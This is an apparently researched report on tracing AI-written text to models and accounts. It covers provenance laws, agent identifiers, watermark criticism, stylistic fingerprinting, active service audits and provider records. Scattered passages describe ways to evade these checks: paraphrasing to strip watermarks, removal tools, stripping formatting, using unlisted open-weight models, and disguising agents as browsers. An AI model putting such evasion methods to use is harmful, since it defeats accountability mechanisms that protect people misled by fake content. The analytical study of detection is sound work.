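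Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the free tool that providers must offer for checking content could not reveal "personal provenance data", which meant personal information and any unique device or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new version instead bans revealing personal information unless the person expressly consents. Providers must first warn the person that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. Providers also may not keep or share personal information from checked files beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. These limits apply to the tool and to what providers learn through it, but they don't expressly forbid a provider from keeping a private record of which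 account received which identifier.

California aims to help people tell real content from fake. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display the labels online. The plan does not include finding the person behind a fake.

| Jurisdiction | Is plain text covered? | What the identifier names | How an investigator could reach a person |
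|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, but the identifier is in file metadata | The provider and an item | Provider logs and identity checks |
| India | No | The platform's computer system | Disclosure of the user's identity by the platform |
| California | No | The provider, the system version and probably an item | No route in the Act itself |

The false comment about the restaurant, posted as plain text, would carry no identifier under any of these laws.

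### Identifiers for agents

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out tasks through other software, such as sending emails, buying goods or posting on websites. One account may run hundreds of agents at once, so the account number alone may not show which agent acted or why. Agents also choose which services to call, and Lavaur and François point out that this makes a request's path harder to predict and trace.

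In *IDs for AI Systems*, published in 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for *instances*, meaning individual running copies of a system, such as a single chat session. They compare these to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other planes of the same type. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up whether it has a safety certificate, or whom to contact to shut it down. After an accident, an investigator could start from the identifier. They think identifiers are most justified where a system can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

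This kind of identifier doesn't establish who is responsible for what the agent did. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses that problem by extending the standards that let people log in to a website through an account with another company. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent to act, and within what limits.

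Suppose the owner of a rival restaurant tells a marketing agent to bring in more customers, and the agent posts the accusation about spoiled meat. Tracing the post to the account would identify the rival and suggest that they had lied. The instance identifier would lead to the session, whose instructions might show that the rival never mentioned the other restaurant. The authorisation might show that the rival had let the agent draft advertisements but not publish anything. Suspicion would then shift towards the company that built or ran the agent. A court would still have to decide who was liable, but it would have a record of what each party had asked for and allowed.

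An agent presents such credentials when it connects to a website. They are not part of the text it posts, so the news site would have to ask for them and store them with the comment. An operator who wanted to avoid being traced could make the agent look like a person using a browser, unless the site refused visitors without credentials. Many sites would hesitate to do that, because human visitors would also have to prove who they are.

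### Misuse that account tracing would miss

If account tracing worked perfectly, all text from every company's hosted models would carry an account identifier that survived any editing and that nobody could forge. It would then be easy to find a romance scammer who runs a bot on a personal account, an agency that sells fake reviews in bulk, or an employee who uses the office subscription to harass a colleague. All of them depend on an account they would not want to lose or have to explain.

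A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no account to trace. From January 2027, California will prohibit websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering models that do not place the required disclosures in their output. Those disclosures cover only images, video and audio, so the rule will not put identifiers in text.

Criminals can also use stolen logins or open accounts with false details. The trace would then identify the right account but the wrong person, and the police might start by questioning the victim of the theft. A ban would close only one of the scammer's accounts. Cohen and colleagues object to platform bans because the scammer can go elsewhere, and a user banned by a model provider can likewise sign up with a competitor. They accept that well-resourced attackers can defeat watermarks, but think a little extra work can make a bad actor's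 job much harder. That is plausible for opportunists, but a fraud ring that already buys phone numbers and bank accounts in bulk would probably treat another banned account as a small expense.

In other cases the account holder did nothing wrong. A security trainer might ask a model for a sample phishing email to show to staff, and one of them might send it to real victims. The identifier would lead to the trainer. The stored conversation could clear the trainer's name, but it would not show who sent the email. A trace can also stop at a company whose app runs on another firm's model.

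Some harmful uses leave no text to check. A fraudster can ask a model which pensioners are the easiest targets, read the answer and then phone them. A mark does nothing while the text stays private. *QuantileMark* treats this as a protection for users, but it protects the fraudster equally well. Account tracing works most reliably on people who use hosted models under their own names and share what they write, and most of them have done nothing that needs investigating.

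## The case against marking text

Some critics think that even a mark naming only the model will mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. They argue that honest users will leave the mark in place, while anyone who wants to deceive will remove it or use a model that doesn't add one. Another objection is that a hidden mark in private writing could help a government or an employer find an anonymous author, whatever its makers first intended.

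### Catching only the careless

In early 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation* that rewording would probably defeat any watermark that relies on word choice, even if a less sophisticated model with no watermark of its own did the rewording. A government that runs disinformation campaigns could also build its own model and leave the output unmarked. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, adds that even tiny models on a personal computer can paraphrase well enough to remove a watermark.

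The technology writer John Gruber was angrier after Anthropic announced its watermark. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), published on his blog Daring Fireball, he predicts that it will cause trouble only for honest users, because dishonest ones will use paraphrasing tools that ignore the rules. He quotes James Padolsey, who warns that watermarks risk "concentrating suspicion on ordinary and assistive users" while working worst against deliberate deception. Padolsey built a web app, Declaude, to remove Claude's mannerisms from text, and Gruber expects it to remove the watermark too.

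Suppose the restaurant owner's first language is Greek, and the owner asks Claude to translate a reply to the false comment. The translated reply carries the full watermark. The accuser used an open-weight model to reword the accusation, so that text probably carries no watermark. If a newspaper ran both texts through Anthropic's detector, only the owner's honest reply would test positive.

Claude's watermark can be both easy to remove and inescapable, for different people. Someone who knows about the mark and wants it gone needs one extra step, while someone who has never heard of it will leave it in everything they write with the model. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that people described the watermark in both ways, but argues that the descriptions can't both be true.

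Supporters of marking reply that a partial signal still helps. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* sets the modest goal of making evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content remains identifiable, and says watermarks will have limited use when the stakes are high. In a forum thread about Boing Boing's *OpenAI could watermark the text ChatGPT generates, but hasn't*, a reader argued that people often misuse AI to save effort, so many won't take even a trivial extra step. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that removing a mark could also make the text worse, because outsiders don't know which words carry it and would have to change many of them.

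This reply is convincing for careless text produced in bulk, such as spam reviews, where a site would gain from catching even half. It is much weaker for a single well-run campaign. Bulk filtering also requires access to detectors. EFF warned that if AI companies keep their detectors to themselves, a social media company would have to send those companies every post to check.

The dispute depends on how much rewording a watermark survives, which experiments can measure, and on how many people who misuse models will bother to reword the text. There is little evidence about how many will. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

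### The complaint about quality

Gruber also argues that a watermark must make text worse, because it sometimes leads the model away from the best word. Goedecke replies in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that models already choose at random between words such as "overcast" and "grey", and that the watermark doesn't change the odds.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's mark, on two open-weight models. They generated three sets of answers to 500 questions, one with the watermark, one without it, and one without it from a different random starting point. The watermark affected the quality of the prose no more than a new starting point did. With the watermark, one model's success rate on 364 programming problems rose from 61.4% to 61.8%, and the other's fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. Outsiders can't run this comparison on Claude because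 they can't switch its watermark off. For prose, though, the results suggest that Gruber is really objecting to random word choice, which was in use long before watermarks.

### Who bears the cost of a positive test

A positive test doesn't show what kind of help the model gave, so people with good reasons for using one come under the same suspicion as other users. *Watermarking & generative AI*, by the international digital rights group Access Now, gives the hypothetical example of a dyslexic person who uses ChatGPT to write more clearly and then faces discrimination because a label credits the AI. In *No way to opt out*, published on Rands in Repose, Michael Lopp describes writing an entire book alone but using AI for editing and research.

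Some workers fear for their income. Slashdot quotes Business Insider's interviews with two people who cancelled their Claude subscriptions. A freelancer worried that an AI label on code for clients could trigger contract penalties. Richard Echols, a consultant, worried about marks on documents that Echols had written and Claude had only edited. The fear about code is probably exaggerated, since the detector in Nemecek and colleagues' tests did barely better than guessing on code. But the freelancer also uses AI for translations, which are much easier to detect.

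Such people can often legally keep quiet about their tools because, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains, laws generally don't require anyone to disclose every use of AI. A full disclosure might not tell readers much anyway. For example, one for The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026), an article on a publishing blog, would include Apple's speech recognition and Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect.

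Much of the evidence for the common criticism that marking text will hurt second-language writers most comes from detectors that look for machine-like style, not watermarks. Meyer, in *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*, cites a 2023 Stanford study in which seven commercial detectors flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 style detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for two commercial detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. Watermark detectors look for a key instead of style, so these results don't carry over directly. A second-language writer who used no AI should be safer with a watermark test than with a poor style detector.

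A watermark test can flag writers who use AI only to correct their grammar more often than those who write alone. *Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a class whose teacher allows AI for grammar correction but nothing more. Small open-weight models edited thousands of student essays, using Aaronson's watermark in the main tests. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of unmarked texts, the test flagged 4% of the essays that students had written alone and 25.5% of those with permitted grammar help.

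In a hypothetical group of 400 students, 200 had permitted help, 180 had none, and 20 had a model write the whole essay. If ten of those 20 reworded the result well enough to avoid detection, the test would flag about 51 students with permitted help, 7 with none and 10 who cheated. About 85% of the flagged students would have followed the rules. A stricter threshold would flag fewer of them but might also miss more cheats.

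Xie and colleagues propose comparing each new essay with past essays by students who followed the rules. The teacher counts the past essays whose mark was at least as strong as the new essay's, adds one, and divides by the number of past essays plus one. If 2 of 99 past essays had a mark that strong, the result is 3/100, or 0.03. The teacher flags any essay with a result of 0.05 or less, which limits false accusations to about 5% of students who follow the rules, if the new students resemble the old ones.

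Second-language students may not resemble the students in the comparison set. A model changes more words in their essays when it corrects the grammar, and each new word can add to the mark in the text. When the comparison set held 385 essays by native speakers and only five by non-native speakers, the method wrongly flagged 12.7% of non-native students who had used only the permitted help. Giving more weight to the non-native essays cut this to 6.4% or 9.7%, depending on the formula. A teacher would have to sort students by first language to apply that correction, which many would find objectionable.

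*Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as proof that bias in text watermarks is "not hypothetical". It also found that three major benchmarks for text watermarks used only English and did not report results separately for different groups of writers. The simulation establishes how the bias can arise, but how large the bias is in a commercial product is unknown. No provider has published how often its detector flags human writing that its model has edited.

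Anthropic warns that its mark doesn't establish authorship, so one could blame the teachers and employers who treat a positive test as proof of cheating. But United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* objects that a professor, a hiring manager or a court may act on a result without reading the company's help pages. Access Now would let users decide whether their text carries a mark. That would protect the dyslexic writer, but people who wanted to deceive would decline the mark too.

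### The precedent of printer dots

Colour laser printers show how a hidden mark can spread through ordinary documents. In the mid-1980s, Xerox and Canon developed patterns of tiny yellow dots that identify the machine that printed a page. Xerox wanted to calm fears that people would use its copiers to counterfeit money. The public learned about the dots in October 2004 from news that Dutch authorities had used them to track counterfeiters.

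A year later, a team led by EFF broke the code for Xerox's DocuColor printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the dots gave the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The team compared test pages sent in by EFF's supporters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*, the team also printed one page repeatedly on the same machine, and Seth Schoen of EFF noticed that part of the pattern stayed the same while other parts gradually changed. Schoen could then tell whether two pages came from the same printer and which came first, so documents can be linked to each other even if nobody knows who owns the printer.

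EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats across every colour page. Most columns hold one number in binary. For the serial number 00654321, four columns hold 00, 65, 43 and 21. The column for 65 has dots in the rows worth 64 and 1, plus a third dot in the top row to make the number of dots odd. If a reader counts an even number of dots in a column, there has been a mistake.

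The US Secret Service admitted that the dots were part of a deal with selected manufacturers, but said it used them only to investigate counterfeiting. EFF replied that no law prevented the government from using them for anything else. Its lawyer Lee Tien warned that the dots would make it easier to find dissenters, such as people printing underground political pamphlets.

In 2017, the news site The Intercept published a scan of a leaked National Security Agency report with the dots still visible. Anyone could read the printer's serial number and the time of printing from them, though the leak had nothing to do with counterfeiting. According to the FBI's affidavit, which does not credit the dots, investigators traced the leak to the contractor Reality Winner through the agency's records of who had printed the report.

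Printer dots and text watermarks differ most in what they contain. A printer's serial number identifies one machine, but the mark in Claude's text, by Anthropic's account, contains nothing about the user. It is more like a dot pattern that gives only the manufacturer's name. Anyone with a magnifying glass and EFF's guide can read the dots on a DocuColor page, whereas detecting a text watermark requires the provider's secret key. Printers also mark pages that people wrote themselves, while a text watermark appears only in writing produced with a model.

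In other ways, a text watermark is harder to escape. Retyping a pamphlet removes the printer's tracking dots, but retyping Claude's paragraph copies the watermark. A 2014 paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, found no law that required printer companies to track users or stopped them from offering an opt-out. EU law does require AI providers to mark their output.

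### A mark without a name

Access Now argues that nobody should have to give personal information to third parties in order to use generative AI, because authorities could use the information to identify dissidents or expose whistleblowers. It considers marks that identify only the model "somewhat less dangerous". WITNESS supports marking AI content in several ways at once, but it asked in comments on the draft EU Code (WITNESS, 2026) that marks contain no personally identifiable information by default. It made the same request for "all types of content" in testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee.

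These groups therefore accept much of the distinction between a model mark and a serial number, but they are partly concerned about later requirements. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* warns that once marking is compulsory, a government can easily require marks to include the user's identity. It draws on a WITNESS report about content credentials in files, which includes a fictional scenario where a film-maker anonymously sends a clip to a press freedom group, unaware that her editing software has attached her name. Pasted text loses such credentials, so the scenario doesn't apply to it, but a provider could comply with an identity requirement by giving each account its own watermark key.

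A mark can also help identify the source of a file without containing a name. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organisation removes its name from footage of a conflict, but the file still identifies the editing tool. The organisation uses the same tool for videos it publishes openly, and few others in the region use it, so a hostile government can guess the source. Similarly, if only three of an office's 40 staff use Claude, a leaked memo with Claude's watermark would put those three under suspicion. The same watermark on a paragraph posted by one of millions of users would reveal almost nothing about who posted it.

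Some users suspect that the watermark already identifies them. Goedecke thinks this is implausible, because a company that wanted to connect users with their text could store every response. Searching through separate keys for hundreds of millions of users would also take a lot of computing and probably match several people by mistake. At one false match per million keys, 300 million keys would produce about 300 false matches. But an employer or government with ten suspects would need the provider to test only ten keys, so the difficulty of a full search would do little to protect someone already under suspicion.

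Outsiders can't verify how providers assign their keys, so Nemecek and colleagues propose that an accredited auditor inspect the process. An audit could support Anthropic's assurance as of the day of the inspection, but the company or a legislature could change the arrangement later.

Checking for a watermark can expose private writing. EFF pointed out that someone who receives a private message may have to share it with an AI company to find out whether it has a watermark. This could happen even if the sender never used AI.

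The severity of the threat to anonymous speech depends partly on whether anyone can learn about users from marks that don't encode their identity, which experiments can test. It also depends on how investigators have found people who used AI. If they relied on account records, removing the watermarks would have done little to protect those people.

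## Can unmarked text reveal which model wrote it?

Text that never had a watermark, or has lost it, can still reveal which model wrote it, because it contains statistical patterns characteristic of that model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to identify which of five chatbots wrote an answer. It was right for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

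The chatbots share a basic design, they all learn by predicting the next token, and their training texts overlap heavily. Much of the difference in how they write seems to arise later, when each developer trains its model to follow instructions and give helpful answers. For four open-weight models, the program's accuracy was 87.3% before this stage and 96.3% after it, although the two tests used different prompts.

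Many of the habits are ordinary. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the" and "and" less often than the other four, and it wrote many answers without bold text or headings.

### How a classifier learns the habits

A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the other 1,000.

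A simple classifier counts single words and pairs of words, giving extra weight to those that few answers contain. Training determines how many points each word or pair adds to or subtracts from each chatbot's total. The classifier then adds up the points for a new text and picks the chatbot with the highest total. This method was right 85.5% of the time. The best classifier started from a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and training adjusted that model until the numbers separated the five chatbots.

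To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed or changed parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting alone, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
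| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Most of the fingerprint is in the word choice, since the classifier did well even when the words were in random order. Formatting alone is also surprisingly informative, but a comment box may discard headings and bold text, in which case the restaurant paragraph would have to be judged by its words. The paragraph is long enough at about 330 tokens, because accuracy improved little beyond 256.

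The classifier had trained on thousands of answers paraphrased in the same way as those it was tested on, so its success with them doesn't necessarily contradict the common view that rewording hides a text's origin. Someone examining a comment from a news site wouldn't know whether a person or a model had reworded it, or how, and so couldn't prepare matching examples.

### From model families to near-identical models

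Telling Claude from ChatGPT is easier than telling two versions of Claude apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as the candidate models become more alike. They collected answers to 799 prompts and trained fairly simple classifiers on features such as layout, grammar, word choice and meaning.

Some of their comparisons involved *distillation*, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Others used LoRA, which adapts a model by adding a small trained correction while leaving its original parameters unchanged. The researchers trained corrections on mathematics problems and applied them at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%.

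| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, one from each of eight families | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Two Llama models (six pairs) | 61–72% | 50% |
| Two models from another family (nine pairs) | 62–94% | 50% |
| A teacher and its distilled student (three pairs) | 75–99.6% | 50% |
| A base model and its light adaptation | 60% for Llama, 70% for Qwen | 50% |
| The same adaptation at neighbouring strengths | 52% for Llama, 57% for Qwen | 50% |

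The figures for light adaptations are averages for classifiers that used only words and short runs of letters. An accuracy of 60% is of little practical use when guessing would achieve 50%. Accuracy varied widely between pairs of models from the same family. The classifier was 83% accurate at separating Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4, but only 62% accurate at separating two sizes of the same Qwen model.

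The accuracy of 81.4% across families is lower than in the five-chatbot test, probably because there were more candidates, far fewer training examples and a simpler classifier. It fell to 71.9% when another model paraphrased the answers in full. When the researchers also removed the opening and closing words, formatting, punctuation and capital letters, it fell to 55.9%, which is still more than four times the accuracy of guessing.

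The task the user gave the model mattered even more. In a separate test on a new set of prompts, the classifier identified the model behind 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, 88% of stories and 85% of explanations, but only 36% of rewrites of a passage the user supplied. A rewriting task leaves the model fewer choices, which is also why watermarks are weak in lightly corrected text. The accusation about spoiled meat could therefore be much easier to trace by its style if somebody asked a model to invent it than if they pasted in a rumour and asked for better grammar.

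Academic abstracts are also hard to attribute. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a classifier was right about 60% of the time when identifying which of four model families had polished an abstract. It also fairly often misclassified human-written abstracts as the work of a model.

Short extracts are even harder to attribute. When Modarres and colleagues tested paraphrased and stripped answers, accuracy across the eight families was about 50% with the whole answer, but only about 22% with the first 50 words and about 27% with the last 50.

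### Questioning a live service

The restaurant owner has one paragraph and can't ask its author for more. A company that pays for access to a model is in a much better position, because it can send the service any question, hundreds of times if necessary. Researchers call this *active* identification, and they call working only from a found text *passive*. Active identification shows which model a service is running, so it helps the owner only if there is already a suspect service to test.

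Very short answers are enough to identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses ten small tasks in four languages, such as naming a random number, colour or animal. Models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner asked most of the 165 models each question 30 times, and the whole survey cost $34.44.

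To compare two sets of answers, the test uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which can be written in terms of entropy:

D = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the two models' answer frequencies, M is the average of the two, and H is entropy in bits. Suppose the advertised model always answers 42, but a service answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half. M is then 75% for 42 and 25% for 47, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. The entropies of P and Q are 0 and 1, so D = 0.81 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.31. D would be 0 if the frequencies were identical and 1 if the two models had no answers in common.

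The test averages this distance over all 40 questions and accepts the service's claim if the result is below a threshold. Bruckner set the threshold so that both kinds of error were equally common, with the test rejecting 7.3% of true claims and accepting 7.3% of false ones. For the true claims, Bruckner compared two halves of one model's answers. The test was less reliable when the two sets of answers came from different companies running the same model.

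Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used everyday requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet" to pick one model from a list of 94. Each model has a profile that records how often it gave each answer. Parikh scores a new answer a to question c against model m with this formula:

score = log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times model m gave that answer, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers given across all the models. The added 0.1 keeps a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

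Suppose a service answers "petrichor" when asked to name a smell. One model gave that answer in 5 of its 6 recorded replies, another never did, and V is 20. Before the logarithm is taken, the first model scores 5.1/8, or 0.64, and the second scores 0.1/8, or 0.0125. The answer therefore favours the first model by a factor of 51. The method combines the evidence from many questions by adding the logarithms. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it named the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

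A single long answer can also identify a model. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to choose 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 by instinct. Their classifier uses how often each number appears and how it relates to the numbers before it. It identified the model 92.72% of the time from one full answer, but only 50.26% of the time from the first 32 numbers. With four answers, its only errors were between models from the same developer.

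All three tests depend on what the service adds to a question. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that an app or provider places before the user's message. Parikh found that the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and one with a persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Asking more questions recovered much of the lost accuracy. When fourteen models answered 31 questions four times each, the method identified them 94% of the time with the generic prompt and 91% with the persona.

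### Services that run a different model

Customers can use active tests to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and a customer sees only the model's name. A seller could save money by running a smaller model, an older one or a compressed copy under that name. In an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, which Bruckner cites, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not match those of the developer's original version.

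Parikh audited OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many such sellers. The audit covered 96 services offering 13 open-weight models and cost $7.20. According to the question test, 92 of the services were running the model they claimed.

The clearest exception was a service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When Parikh asked for its name and maker, it answered Gemma 4 and Google in two of three tries. Models divide text into tokens differently, and the token counts the service billed for also matched Gemma's. For three test messages, it charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, as did other sellers of Gemma, while sellers of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21.

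The seller replied that it was running Meta's official version but did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter confirmed the counts from its own records and by October 20 had stopped listing the service. Until then, customers who let OpenRouter choose a seller could have received Gemma without knowing. On the day of the audit, four of ten such requests for Maverick came back with the suspect service's token counts.

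The other three mismatches were less clear. One service advertised Kimi K2.5 but answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2. Other sellers' copies of Kimi K2.5 also answered like Kimi K2 when Parikh switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so the service may have been running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off. Parikh could not determine what the remaining two, sold as Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were running.

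The two audits used different tests, which may explain why their estimates of how common the problem is seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues tested whether a service's answers matched the original exactly, whereas Parikh tested which known model they resembled most. When Parikh also compared each service with others selling the same model, 22 of the 96 differed noticeably, although 18 of those still matched the advertised model most closely. Compression, a different reasoning setting or an added system prompt can change a model's answers without making it a different model.

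Prompts often contain added text that an auditor may not be able to see. Parikh asked several models for today's date in a single line. The line was 12 tokens long on GPT-4o, but the charge on Grok 4.7 was for 1,247, so about 1,200 tokens of unseen text probably came before the question. A dishonest seller could also recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, but neither researcher tested this.

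### Traces that pass from one model to another

Fingerprints can also offer clues to a model's ancestry, because distillation passes on style as well as skill. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier that could tell the two families apart 96.5% of the time was right only 59.8% of the time after this training. They also trained two copies of a single Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

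*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) uses this effect to look for the teacher of a distilled model. Its method, ATLAS, learns the structure of text from each model family and measures which family's patterns make a new text most likely. It found the known teacher of every distilled model in the tests.

Those tests had a known answer, but in a real dispute a resemblance has several possible explanations. The Llama and Gemma models trained on ChatGPT conversations came to resemble each other, though neither had learned from the other. Two companies' models could also resemble each other because both companies used the same third-party data. A measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same value in both directions, so it can't show which model came first.

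For example, the company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between its answers and those of the open-weight model Qwen3 235B. That is about the typical distance between two halves of a single model's answers. In Parikh's test, each model was also the other's closest match. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5. The resemblance is a good reason to ask about one, but as Parikh points out, it doesn't prove that either model derives from the other.

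Models can also be related without giving similar answers. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's test its answers resembled Qwen's more than any Llama model's. Heavy further training can overwrite the patterns a model inherits.

An inherited watermark is stronger evidence than an inherited style. A model may use the word "overall" often for many reasons, but a preference for the particular words that a secret key favours is hard to explain unless the model learned from watermarked text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model inherits Meta's watermark in this way. A teacher model wrote watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the 2,352 solutions that were correct and passed their other quality checks.

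They then showed the student each solution, one token at a time, and recorded its top prediction for the next token. They scored these predictions with the key, much as a detector scores the words of a text. The student might have copied a marked phrase from earlier in the same solution, so they scored each short run of preceding tokens only once per solution. The student predicted the key's words so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about 4 in 10¹¹⁰. Watermarks of the kinds that Aaronson and Google DeepMind designed also passed to students.

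Learning from marked solutions raised the student model's score on a school mathematics test from 64.5% to 79.9%. A student that learned from unmarked solutions scored 75.5%.

The test needs the secret key, the solutions used in training and the student's prediction at every step, which a rival company is unlikely to provide for a closed model. A positive result would show that the student had learned from marked text, but not how its developer obtained that text. The developer might have bought a dataset without knowing where it came from.

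### Missing candidates and new versions

Most classifiers choose from a fixed list of models and have no option for "none of these". Sun and colleagues left one chatbot out of the training and then gave the classifier that chatbot's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. If the restaurant paragraph came from a model that wasn't on the list, such a classifier would give the owner the name of the wrong model.

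Recent general-purpose models can attempt the task without a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, asking which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, they were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason.

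This is a serious weakness if someone is trying to hide. A careful author of false reviews would have good reason to use an open-weight model, and an examiner might then wrongly attribute the text to a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

*Who's Behind the Text?* reports that existing methods also often become much less accurate on later versions of a model and on unfamiliar kinds of writing. A classifier therefore needs regular updates, and *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) deals with the risk that these updates make it less accurate on older models. According to *MultiGhostBench* (2026), most earlier methods for identifying the source model generalise poorly beyond their training examples, and research on languages other than English has mainly tried to detect whether a machine wrote the text at all. A classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on English answers was 39% accurate on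 Chinese ones, compared with 84% for a classifier trained on Chinese.

A classifier may also learn something other than the model's style. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied stored answers from five services to questions about gifts, companies and products. A classifier identified the service 97.84% of the time from the first 800 characters of an answer, and 95.79% of the time from formatting statistics alone. When it was then tested on answers written with web search switched on, it recognised none of the 120 from Grok. The version of Grok may also have changed, but the classifier had probably learned how a particular service laid out its answers at the time, and that layout changed with the set-up.

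### How precisely a text can be traced

A fingerprint in a found text is most useful for identifying the model's family, if the family is well known and the user left the model some freedom. Identifying the exact version is less reliable, and for closely related models it can be little better than guessing. Querying a live service gives much better results, although many of the remaining errors still involve closely related versions.

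A text contains very little information about anything finer than the model version, such as the settings used. Sun and colleagues tried to tell which of five temperature settings had produced a Llama model's answers, and were right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Active tests can reveal more. FLIPS, a method Parikh describes, prompts models for random-looking sequences and counts the same model with a different system prompt or level of compression as a separate instance. It distinguished 237 instances with up to 96% accuracy. In principle, such a test could identify a company's customised chatbot, but the result would be the same for every user of that chatbot.

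None of these methods identifies the user. Desai and colleagues did get models to identify the writers of some human-written texts, mostly people who had published a lot online, but the models relied on those people's own prose. If the owner of a rival restaurant typed one line into a chatbot and posted the reply, the text would have the chatbot's style and almost none of the owner's.

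## Can provider records tie unmarked text to one conversation?

A chatbot writes in much the same style for everyone, but it rarely gives two users the same long answer. If the provider has kept its conversations, it can search them for an unmarked text and may find the exchange that produced it. The search can fail if the text is short or heavily reworded, or if the provider no longer has the conversation.

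### Why long answers rarely repeat

If a model's entropy averages 0.5 bits per token, a 200-token answer holds 100 bits, and a typical one has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰. A 20-token answer holds only 10 bits, so a typical one has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

If a million people ask the same question and get 200-token answers, the chance that at least two of them get the same text is about 4 in 10¹⁹. With 20-token answers, about 1,000 people get each text, so a search of the provider's records for that text would return about 1,000 conversations.

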